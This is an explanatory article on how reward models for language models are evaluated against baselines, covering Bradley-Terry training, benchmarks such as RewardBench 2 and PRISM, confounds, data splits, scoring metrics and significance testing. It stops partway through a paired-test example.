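# How reward models are compared with baselines, and what distorts the comparison

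## What is a reward model compared with, and why?

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of chatbots and other language models use the scores as a stand-in for human judgment, because training a language model produces far more responses than people could grade. The reward model learns from comparisons in which annotators, who may be people or other AI systems, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training pushes the model to score the marked response higher.

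Researchers who propose a new reward model have to show that it is better than some alternative, called the baseline. What the result means depends largely on which baseline they choose. A model that agrees with annotators on 67% of new comparisons does well compared with a coin toss but poorly compared with a free model that reaches 70%.

### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response gives three short steps, and the other gives the same steps after two paragraphs on the chemistry of tannins. An annotator prefers the short one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's preference form a preference pair, in which the short response is "chosen" and the long one is "rejected".

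To learn from this pair, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which analysts have long used to rank players and teams. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it gives every item a hidden positive strength *p*, and a judge picks item *i* over item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* gives:

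P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the short response at 1.4 and the long one at 0.4, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Scores of 8.4 and 7.4 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

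*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one interpretation of the 73%. Every response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. About 73 of 100 randomly drawn annotators would then pick the short response. This interpretation treats disagreement between annotators as random scatter around a value they all share. Researchers who build personalised reward models, whose scores also depend on which user is judging, doubt this.

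Training minimises a loss, which is large when the model's scores fit the annotator's choice badly. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(*r* of chosen − *r* of rejected). In the example, it is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator had preferred the long response, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.31, and training would have adjusted them almost three times as strongly. Pairs that the model already gets right by a wide margin barely affect training.

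In a public chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models, Sun and colleagues count more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, which is plenty to estimate a score for each. In preference data for reward models, a given response usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to predict a score from the text, including for responses that nobody has compared with anything. Developers therefore start from a pretrained language model, the backbone, and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of the text into one number. Much of the finished model's ability is already in the backbone before it is trained on any preference pairs, which matters for comparing reward models fairly.

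*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several uses of reward model scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores guide the language model's training. Developers also use scores to select good responses as training data.

### The baselines, from weak to strong

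Most papers report pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50% for pairs. (Most of *RewardBench 2* requires the model to find one good response among four, so chance there is 25%.) A model that beats chance has learned something that carries over to new pairs, but its accuracy doesn't show what it learned.

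A trivial rule, such as "choose the longer response", is a better test. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this rule matches annotators' preferences on three datasets. The rule reached 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%, while trained reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%. On the first dataset, the trained model was only 5.8 points ahead of a rule that ignores what the responses say. When the researchers balanced the datasets so that length no longer favoured either response, newly trained models reached only 52.6% on the first dataset but 61.9% and 73.1% on the other two, where they had clearly learned more than length.

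Length does not predict preferences well in every dataset. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that counting words predicts only 50.8% of choices in Community Alignment, a large dataset of individual users' preferences. They also found a much worse shortcut in the released code for LoRe, a personalised method, which stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%, but fell to about 59% once the formatting was fixed, which was no better than the existing reward model LoRe builds on. Testing the rule "choose the response without brackets" would have exposed the problem in minutes, which is a good reason to try a few trivial rules on any new dataset.

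The next baseline is the untrained backbone. It has no scoring layer, so researchers usually prompt it to choose the better response. If the reward model beats this baseline, training on preference pairs has given it an ability that the backbone did not already show when prompted.

The next two baselines come from outside the project. An off-the-shelf reward model is one that someone else has trained, typically on large public collections of preference pairs, and that researchers use unchanged. An LLM judge is a general language model, often a very large one, prompted to compare two responses or rate each. A new model that beats these offers something users could not simply download or rent. Size is a poor guide to which baseline is harder to beat. Among the models Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1%, while Google's far larger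 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% as a judge.

Another baseline is a pooled model, a single reward model fitted to all the annotators' pairs without regard to who gave which label. It has seen the same kind of prompts, responses and people as the test set, which can be a large advantage. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these baselines on two sets of real users' choices. The paper's own method writes a short description of each user, a "persona", from that user's past choices and adds it to the prompt, with or without examples of those choices. Every row below except chance and Gemini uses the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

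| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Untrained backbone, prompted as a judge | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Three earlier personalised reward models | 54.9–56.7% | 54.2–58.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled model with personas added | 67.3–69.7% | 62.7–63.1% |

The pooled model scores far higher than the earlier personalised ones. If it were left out of the comparison, the best persona version would appear to gain 13 points on Chatbot Arena. Against the pooled model, that version gains 1.4 points, well within a margin of error of more than 5, and on PRISM it scores slightly lower. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend their personas mainly for LLM judges.

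Part of the pooled model's lead, however, may come from extra training data. It trained on the unfiltered data, about 23,000 entries for Chatbot Arena, while the filtered benchmark built for the personalised methods holds 1,338 pairs in all. The Gemini figure for Chatbot Arena may also be inflated, because the votes are public and Ryan and colleagues think it plausible that Google tuned recent Gemini models on them.

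The last baseline, the individual model, matters only for personalised methods. It is a separate reward model for each user, trained only on that user's pairs. With unlimited data it would be hard to improve on. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight approaches on three datasets and found it a strong baseline, second only to a method that learns from all users jointly, which beat it by up to 6%. Beating the individual model shows that a method learns something useful from other users' choices. But those datasets had 53,000 to 333,000 samples and only five to eight users. The median Chatbot Arena user in the table above supplied seven pairs, and a reward model trained on seven pairs is a weak baseline. The order of strength is therefore rough and can change with the amount of data per user.

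### Two claims that need different baselines

Papers on reward models tend to claim both that their method learns a given set of preferences better and that the resulting model is better than existing ones. Either claim can be true without the other, and each needs a different comparison.

A claim about a method should be tested against a pooled model with the same training pairs and backbone, so that only the method differs. Recent papers have moved in this direction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) trains a reward model with and without a description of the user, keeping the optimisation settings the same. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) gives every method the same two backbones and tunes the baselines as their original papers recommend. Those backbones, with only about half a billion and one billion parameters, are adequate for ranking methods, but the best method might still lose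 to a larger, publicly available reward model.

The claim about a product calls for a comparison with the best off-the-shelf model available, whatever its size or training data. Someone choosing a reward model for a chatbot wants the most accurate one they can afford to run, and does not much care whether the accuracy comes from a better loss function or better data. The best available model changes over time, so a baseline that was the obvious choice a year ago may be weak now.

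Eldagla and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a personalised reward model beating an off-the-shelf one for reasons other than personalisation. They started from Skywork, a widely used off-the-shelf reward model, which predicted 64.0% of held-out choices in Community Alignment. They then fitted a personalised model on top of it, in which each user's score has a shared part and a personal part, and this beat Skywork by 3.0 points. When they set every personal part to zero, leaving a pooled model, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. The whole gain came from fitting the shared part to the dataset, although a paper that compared the personalised model only with Skywork could have presented it as a success for personalisation.

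The method appears able to find personal tastes, at least when those tastes are strong. On artificial users with sharply conflicting preferences, a single shared model scored 52.2%, while models of each user's own taste scored 91.1%. The researchers add that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences of a different form, that their method would miss.

### Confounds

A confound is a difference between the compared models, other than the method under test, that could explain the gap between them. In an invented example, a team applies a new training method to a recent backbone and reaches 72%. Its baseline, a pooled model from an earlier project, uses an older backbone and reaches 66%. The paper reports a gain of six points.

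Now suppose somebody trains the two missing combinations. The pooled model reaches 71% on the recent backbone, and the new method reaches 67% on the older one. The method adds one point on either backbone. The other five points came from the newer backbone, and any team could have gained them by switching to it.

Gaps of this size are realistic. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different backbones on the same mix of preference data, trying several training settings for each and keeping the best result. The average score was 64.9% starting from the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, 72.8% from the version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions, and 73.3% from a similar version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The two Llama backbones have the same size and the same name apart from the word "Instruct", so if a paper describes both of its models as "based on Llama 8B", a difference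 in backbone could still account for about eight points of the gap between them.

A confound can also favor the baseline. If the baseline has a stronger backbone or more training pairs, a real improvement may look like a tie or a loss. Besides differences in backbone, common confounds are leaked test data, unequal tuning, unequal training data and compute, surface cues such as length and formatting, and noise in the annotators' labels.

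## Which datasets and test sets are used?

A comparison tests only the skills that its data require. General benchmarks label one response as better for everybody, so a model does well on them by judging what people prefer on average. Datasets that record who made each choice also let researchers study individual taste. Simulated datasets replace people with a program that chooses by a fixed rule. This makes the labels cheap and consistent, but it is unclear whether anyone actually chooses that way.

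### General benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench in 2024, and most later benchmarks build on it. It gives a reward model a prompt and two responses, in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety, and counts how often the model scores the better response higher. According to *Personalized RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues used a smaller language model to write the worse responses, which can make them easy to spot. They also reused prompts that were already public.

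Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it, although part of that drop comes from having four responses to choose from, which makes a correct guess less likely. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, selected from about 3,000 candidates. Around 70% are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them.

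The right response is determined differently across the benchmark's six domains. For the 475 factuality prompts, two language models judged every response separately, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed. For the 160 prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", a small program checks whether the response complies. For the 183 mathematics prompts, the researchers took the most common answer as provisionally correct and then checked every item by hand. For the 450 safety prompts, GPT-4o graded responses against written rules, and the researchers again verified every item. The 495 "focus" prompts test whether a model notices an off-topic answer. The researchers produced these answers by having a language model respond to a slightly altered prompt. The remaining 102 prompts, called "ties", have several right answers. If the prompt is to name a colour of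 the rainbow, a good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above "brown".

Code determines the labels for precise instructions, while the factuality labels come from two language models. An LLM judge that makes the same mistakes as those two models would look more accurate on factuality than it is.

RewardBench 2 is now also called *RewardEval*. The website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists it under that name, with an abstract that is otherwise the same. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) still used the older name, "RewardBench v2", in September 2026.

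Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) takes many of its labels from people. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes 16,038 votes that some 6,120 Chatbot Arena users cast on answers from 20 models, without knowing which models they were comparing. A separate part of PPE labels responses by correctness instead of votes. It has 2,555 questions from five existing tests with checkable answers, and 32 responses per question, for a total of 81,760 responses.

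The votes and correctness parts of PPE measure different things. Always choosing the longer response agrees with 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, but picks the correct response only 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. OffsetBias, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, agrees with slightly fewer of those votes (59.1%) but ranks third on correctness (64%). A paper that reports only one part of PPE can therefore give a one-sided view of how well a reward model performs.

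Wang and colleagues also tested their model on RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges. Zhou and Li (2026) note in *RMGAP* that RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios and proposed best-of-N selection as a test format. Together with PPE and RewardBench 2, these benchmarks cover chat, instruction following, mathematics, code, reasoning, factuality and safety. None of them tests whether a model can distinguish between different users' tastes.

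RMGAP tests whether a reward model can pick the response whose style fits the prompt, without assuming that one style suits everybody. Zhou and Li had language models answer each original prompt, such as a request to define armed robbery, in four clearly different styles. For each answer, a model then wrote a new prompt that only that answer fits. The terse, formal answer goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and the casual, wordy one with a request from somebody running a safety workshop for teenagers. Every new prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 items has four responses and twelve prompts. The best of the 24 reward models tested picked the matching response 49% of the time, where chance is 25%.

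RMGAP needs no data about users because each prompt makes clear what the user wants. Real users often don't make this clear, so a reward model has to infer it from their earlier choices.

### Choices by real, distinguishable people

In Reddit TL;DR, annotators compare two summaries of a Reddit post, and the dataset records which annotator gave each label. A few annotators gave many of the labels. Dong and colleagues list 179,000 samples for the dataset and use only the five annotators who gave the most labels, because they supplied enough for individual models. The drawback is that the task is narrow, so people have fewer ways to disagree about a summary than about a chatbot's advice on a family conflict.

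Chatbot Arena users can ask about anything, but most vote only a few times. The version that Ryan and colleagues used for their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. Many of these users came to test the models rather than to get help. Ryan and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than five preference pairs, which removed more than 10,000 users. They also dropped questions whose answers don't depend on taste and pairs on which five LLM judges all agreed. That left 131 users with a median of seven pairs each.

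In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn more about each rater, so they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to fill in a survey about themselves and what they want from AI, and then hold about six conversations with chatbots. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening prompt, each from a different model, and rated every one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. For the rest of the conversation, they rated two responses at a time, both from the model they had liked best. The dataset holds 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

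For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses within 50 words, partly so that length would not drive the ratings. They also asked participants to spend four of their six conversations on their values or a controversial subject. People disagree more about these topics than about practical questions such as how to write a spreadsheet formula, so a personalised model may gain more on PRISM than it would in everyday use.

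Researchers have to derive preference pairs from the ratings. Four ratings of 80, 65, 60 and 30 give six possible pairs. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, which removes the pair of 65 and 60 and leaves five. These five are not independent, because if a participant prefers the response rated 80 to the one rated 65, and that one to the one rated 30, the preference for 80 over 30 follows. After this and other filtering, the median PRISM user has 22 pairs from 14 prompts.

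The amount of data also depends on which turns a paper includes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses only the opening turns of PRISM conversations, where responses come from different models and differ more. This leaves 29,347 responses from 1,396 participants, about 21 each, which is fewer than half of the ratings in PRISM.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to images. In its web application, people type a prompt, see two generated images and pick the better one or declare a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again. The training set has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users, an average of 133 each, and a later version has more than a million examples. The examples are less varied than these figures suggest, since each prompt accounts for about 16 of them. The test set has 500 examples, each from a different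 user, so it suits claims about users in general but cannot show how well a model predicts any one user's choices.

On Pick-a-Pic, friends and colleagues of the researchers scored 68.0% at predicting which images users chose. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the metric gives partial credit for ties. Some of the gap between the judges' score and 100% is probably noise, but these judges also did not know what the user had in mind.

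### Why the number of pairs per user matters

A single choice has many possible explanations. Someone who picks a short, formal answer without bullet points may have chosen it for any of those features, or because only that answer got a fact right. More pairs help to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose a method checks ten independent traits, such as length and formality, in the choices of a user who cares about none of them. With seven pairs, each trait has a 12.5% chance of matching at least six choices in either direction. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 74%, so the method will probably detect a preference the user does not have. With 22 pairs, the chance that any trait matches at least 19 choices, about the same proportion, is below 1%. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, which they are not in PRISM, so they understate the risk of false matches there.

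Researchers also need to hold back some pairs for testing. Ryan and colleagues test on the last 30% of each user's conversations, which is about two pairs for a user with seven. Two pairs are too few to judge how well a model predicts that user's preferences, so only the average over many users is informative.

Information other than a participant's choices can slightly improve a judge's accuracy. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 model as a judge on a sample of PRISM and gave it parts of each participant's survey. Its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.3% with demographic details, and to 64.2% with the participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave.

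### Simulated users

Simulating users removes the shortage of pairs. P-SOUPS, an early example, comes from *Personalized Soups* (2023), a paper on merging models that each serve one preference. According to Dong and colleagues, each simulated user has one of two opposed preferences for each of expertise, informativeness and style, which makes eight possible personas, and a language model writes responses to suit different personas. The version in their comparison has 53,000 samples and six users. Because the preferences are opposites, the users disagree about nearly every pair.

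*PersonalLLM* (2024) simulates users with ten existing reward models. Each user is a set of weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted average of the ten models' scores. Different weights can therefore produce different preferences. For example, with only two reward models, model A might score response X at 2 and response Y at 1, while model B scores X at 0 and Y at 3. A user with a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B scores X at 1.6 and Y at 1.4, and prefers X. A user with the weights swapped scores X at 0.4 and Y at 2.6, and prefers Y.

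A setting called α determines how much the users differ. When α is very small, each user's tastes nearly match those of one of the ten reward models, and when it is large, the users' tastes become similar. The choice of α therefore also determines how much a personalised method can gain.

Papers also use different versions of PersonalLLM under the same name, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. The original analysis sampled populations of 1,000 users. Dong and colleagues used eight reward models as eight users, with 333,000 samples. *Using Context Is Not Enough* trains on 10,000 samples from 100 users and tests on 2,000, half from those users and half from 20 new ones.

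UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are simpler datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for several qualities. Each simulated user always prefers the response rated higher on one quality. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty. UF-P-4 adds users who value instruction following and users who value truthfulness. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, each sample comes with four of the user's other choices. For UF-P-2, a single choice on which the two types disagree is enough to identify the user's type and therefore all of their preferences, whereas real people's preferences are harder to summarize.

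Simulated users have the advantage of never contradicting themselves. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers also know the rule behind every simulated choice, so they can run experiments that would be hard with people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reversed labels among a user's earlier choices so that the rule implied the opposite preference on the test pair. Models that read those choices in the prompt changed their prediction only 14% of the time. With a real user, nobody could be sure what the right prediction was after such a reversal.

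Simulating users requires assumptions about their taste. PersonalLLM models each user as a weighted average of ten reward models, so if all ten score X above Y, no simulated user can prefer Y. Simulated users also keep the same taste in every situation, whereas Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers brevity while driving and more expressive answers in a casual setting.

Some researchers instead have a language model play the user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) gave GPT-4o the profiles of the 1,500 PRISM participants and collected about 110,000 choices, about 73 per user. These choices are GPT-4o's guesses at what real people would prefer, and users simulated this way may be too alike. When *PersonalLLM* tried prompting with personas, the simulated users strongly favoured four of the eight language models that had written the responses.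 In a paper that uses "PRISM", the labels may come from the participants or from GPT-4o's imitation of them, so readers need to check which.

The table lists the main datasets. Where a dataset has several versions, it gives the one in the study named.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Users | Pairs or other units | Test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (RewardEval) | LLM judges, programs and manual checks | None | 1,865 prompts | Mostly one right response among four |
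| PPE, votes | Chatbot Arena users | 6,120 | 16,038 pairs | Pairs |
| PPE, correctness | Tests with checkable answers | None | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Pairs and best-of-N |
| RMGAP | Prompts written to fit one response | None | 1,097 items | Pairs and one in four |
| Reddit TL;DR (Dong and colleagues) | Human annotators | 5 busiest | 179,000 samples listed | Pairs |
| Chatbot Arena, filtered (Ryan and colleagues) | Chatbot users | 131 | 1,338 pairs, median 7 per user | Pairs |
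| PRISM, filtered (Ryan and colleagues) | Paid participants' ratings | 723 | 16,705 pairs, median 22 per user | Pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of an image generator | 4,375 in training | 583,747 training examples | 500 pairs, one per user, ties allowed |
| P-SOUPS (Dong and colleagues) | Opposed personas | 6 | 53,000 samples | Pairs |
| PersonalLLM (*Using Context Is Not Enough*) | Mixtures of ten reward models | 100 in training, 120 in test | 10,000 training, 2,000 test | Pairs, half from new users |
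| UF-P-2 (*Using Context Is Not Enough*) | Rating on one quality | 2 types | 7,516 training, 832 test | Pairs |
| UF-P-4 (*Using Context Is Not Enough*) | Rating on one quality | 4 types | 15,740 training, 1,660 test | Pairs |

### Which claims the data can support

General benchmarks are suitable for testing whether a reward model is better than the alternatives for general use. They cannot show whether it has learned individual tastes, because the correct answer is the same for every user, but they can measure how much personalisation reduces general performance. Dong and colleagues ran personalised models on RewardBench and found declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning.

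Researchers need choices made by individual people to claim that a method predicts what those people prefer. Even then, the result applies most directly to similar users and prompts. For example, a gain among PRISM participants discussing abortion may not carry over to programmers asking for code. If the method ties with a pooled model, the users may have had much the same taste, or they may have supplied too few pairs for any method to find the differences.

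Simulated users can show that a method recovers the kinds of tastes that researchers built into them. Failure on this test is more informative than success. A method that cannot learn from perfectly consistent users with plenty of data is unlikely to learn from seven noisy choices. A method that succeeds may still add almost nothing on real people's choices, as happened with the one that Eldagla and colleagues tested.

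## How is a comparison split, scored and tested for chance?

Two teams can test the same two reward models on the same dataset and name different winners. The result depends heavily on which preference pairs they hold out for testing and how they combine the scores into one number. The gap they report may also be no larger than chance or a change in software settings would produce.

### Splitting the data

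Researchers train on one part of a dataset, choose settings on a second part (the validation set) and test on the rest. The simplest split assigns each preference pair to a part at random. This works only if the pairs have nothing in common, but in most preference datasets some pairs have something in common.

PRISM shows the problem well because one turn of a conversation can yield several pairs. The four ratings from earlier, 80, 65, 60 and 30, give five pairs once researchers drop the near-tie. Suppose a random split sends 80% of all pairs to training, and the pair of 80 and 30 lands in the test set. There is then an 87% chance that the training set contains at least one chain linking the two, either 80 over 65 and 65 over 30, or 80 over 60 and 60 over 30. A model that has only memorised scores for these four texts gets the test pair right.

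The safe way to split the data is by whole conversation, because keeping the pairs from each turn together can still expose test answers during training. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that the chatbot that gave the best opening response also answers the rest of the conversation. The history attached to later turns therefore includes the winning opening response, so a model that trains on the second turn has seen which response won the first.

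A split by prompt puts all pairs with the same prompt in either the training set or the test set. This matters in datasets such as Pick-a-Pic, where many examples share a prompt. The split shows whether a model can handle new prompts, though the model may have trained on other choices by the same people.

A split by user tests the model on people who are absent from its training data. *PEBS* (2026), a method for adjusting reward model scores to individual raters, splits PRISM this way, with 21,474 training pairs from 1,113 participants and 5,402 test pairs from another 278. A pooled model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone reaches 64.0% on the new participants. *PersRM-R1* (2025), which learns writing styles, also uses different authors for its training, validation and test sets, so a model cannot score well by remembering authors from training.

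A personalised reward model needs some information about a new user, so researchers usually give it a few of that user's labelled pairs and test it on the rest. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits users equally into seen and unseen groups. On Reddit TL;DR, each seen user contributes 100 or 150 training pairs, and the model can learn each unseen user's taste from 50 pairs. Fifty is generous compared with the benchmark by Ryan and colleagues, where the median PRISM user has 22 pairs in total. A good result with 50 pairs therefore does not show that a method would work for most of those users.

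*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* divides users and prompts at the same time:

| | Prompts from training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Users from training | Training set | Validation set |
| New users | Calibration set | Test set |

The model learns the new users' tastes from the calibration set, and the researchers then test it on prompts that are also new to it. This test is demanding, but it requires many users to judge the same prompts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the researchers had a language model add simulated choices.

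Models in the same comparison can differ in which users they have seen. Ryan and colleagues test on 378 PRISM users and give the personalised methods some of each user's earlier choices. Their pooled model also trains on those choices, and on everything else except these users' test pairs. This seems fair, since every model has access to the earlier choices. Withholding them from the pooled model would put the baseline at a disadvantage.

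A single split may also raise or lower a score by chance. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* holds out each user in five different splits. Random assignment often held out the same two users together in four or all five, which makes it hard to separate their individual effects. The researchers therefore arranged the splits so that no two users were held out together more than three times.

### Turning scores into a number

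For N test pairs, the formula for pairwise accuracy is:

Pairwise accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[*r*(chosen) > *r*(rejected)]

The bracket is 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 otherwise. Even an ideal model would fall short of 100% because the labels are noisy.

In this formula, a tie counts as a mistake. Reward models with a scoring layer rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but LLM judges that rate responses in whole numbers often do. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, found that tie rates for such judges often exceeded 40 to 60%, while its own reward models tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer.

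The treatment of ties can therefore decide which model ranks higher. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video. VisionReward ranked seventh when ties counted as wrong and second when the researchers left them out. It scored 21% of the pairs as ties and was right on 71.3% of the rest. PickScore, which almost never ties, fell from second to fifth with the same change, although its answers stayed the same.

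Two papers also score ties differently on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues give an LLM judge half credit if it assigns the right response the same rating as one wrong response. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives no credit for such a tie. A judge that ties this way on 20% of prompts would score ten percentage points lower in the second paper.

LLM judges that compare two responses directly may also favour whichever one comes first. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs every comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ.

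**Choosing the best of four.** For M prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses each, as in most of RewardBench 2, the metric is:

Best-of-four accuracy = (1/M) Σ 1[*r*(chosen) > highest *r*(rejected)]

When a reward model has to pick the chosen response out of four, chance is 25%, and scoring any rejected response above the chosen one fails the whole prompt. Zhou and Li report that the best model on RMGAP gets 49% on sets of four and 70% on pairs. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, the model would win all of them only 34% of the time (0.7³). But all three involve the same chosen response, so a high score for it helps in each.

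**AUC.** Some papers report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Suppose each test pair has a first and a second response in arbitrary order, and *d* is the model's score for the first minus its score for the second. Then:

AUC = P(*d* when the user prefers the first > *d* when the user prefers the second)

The probability refers to two randomly drawn pairs, one of each kind, and chance is again 50%. Suppose *d* is 2.0 and −0.1 on two pairs where the user prefers the first response, and −0.2 and −3.0 on two where the user prefers the second. The model gets only the −0.1 pair wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. Its AUC is 100%, because both values in the first group exceed both values in the second. AUC and accuracy are therefore not interchangeable, and it is not always clear which one a paper reports. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* compares three personalised methods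 in a table whose figures are called AUC in the text and win rates in the caption.

**Log-loss and calibration.** Accuracy ignores how confident a model is. Log-loss, the quantity that Bradley-Terry training minimises, does not:

Log-loss = −(1/N) Σ log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of pairs. One always gives its preferred response a probability of 70%, and its log-loss is 0.61. The other always gives 99%, and its log-loss is 1.39, twice as bad as the 0.69 of a model that always says 50%. The first model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A common measure of miscalibration sorts pairs into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

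Calibration error = Σ (*n* of group / N) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

This is 0 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten changes its log-loss and calibration, but not its accuracy or its choices in best-of-N sampling.

**The Ties score.** For the "ties" prompts in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues use a weighted combination of two tests. The first is whether every right answer scores above every wrong one. The second concerns margins:

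lowest right − highest wrong > highest right − lowest right

In the rainbow example, a model that scores "red" at 5.0, "green" at 4.6 and "brown" at 3.0 passes both tests, since the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.6) is larger than the gap between "red" and "green" (0.4). If it scores "green" at 3.2 instead, it still ranks the answers correctly but fails the second test, since the gaps are now 0.2 and 1.8. Training a language model on those scores would push it towards "red" for no good reason.

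**The worst-served user.** A high average can conceal users for whom the model works badly, so a paper on personalisation may also report the lowest accuracy for any user:

Worst-user accuracy = min over users *u* of accuracy(*u*)

With few pairs per user, the accuracy for the worst-served user mostly measures luck. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time for each of 278 users, and each has 20 test pairs. The lowest accuracy will typically be about 35%, although the model serves everyone equally well. The average for the worst-served tenth of users is steadier, but luck affects it too.

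### Averaging over pairs, users or domains

Every average involves a choice of weights. In this invented example, one user supplies most of the pairs:

| | Test pairs | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 64 (80%) | 56 (70%) |
| Ben | 10 | 5 (50%) | 7 (70%) |
| Chloe | 10 | 5 (50%) | 7 (70%) |
| Average over pairs | | 74% | 70% |
| Average over users | | 60% | 70% |

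Model A wins by four points when every pair counts equally, but loses by ten when every user counts equally. The average over users is the natural choice for a claim that a method serves individual people better. The same issue arises when some prompts have many more pairs than others. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) averages the results within each prompt, then across prompts.

The weighting of domains can also reverse the ranking of real models. Malik and colleagues give the six domains of RewardBench 2 equal weight, so each "ties" prompt counts nearly five times as much as each "focus" prompt. With these weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5% and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reward model, scores 78.4%. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 84.4% to 80.4%, largely because it does better on the focus prompts.

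A macro-average gives each group equal weight, while a micro-average gives each example equal weight. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, noticed that the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 had used a macro-average for JudgeBench, where the official score is a micro-average. They reported 83% for their best model, slightly below the score they measured for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Wang measured a micro-average of 82% for the same model, which is above the 80.9% for o3-mini-high on the official leaderboard.

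### Could the gap be luck?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. Many papers report a margin of error for each model separately. *Personalized RewardBench* uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for percentages, and finds margins of about 3 points with 767 to 1,074 pairs per domain. The paper concludes that its rankings are robust. However, with margins of that size, the order of models only two or three points apart is uncertain. Separate margins also don't account for all the models having judged the same pairs.

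A paired test does. Suppose models A and B judge the same 500 pairs. Both are right on 300 and both are wrong on 100. A alone is right on 60, and B alone is right on 40. A's accuracy is therefore 72%, B's is 68%, and the gap is 4 points. The 400 pairs on which they are both right or both wrong do not favour either model, so what matters is whether a split of 60 to 40 is more uneven than luck would make it:

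*z* = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 20 / 10 = 2.0

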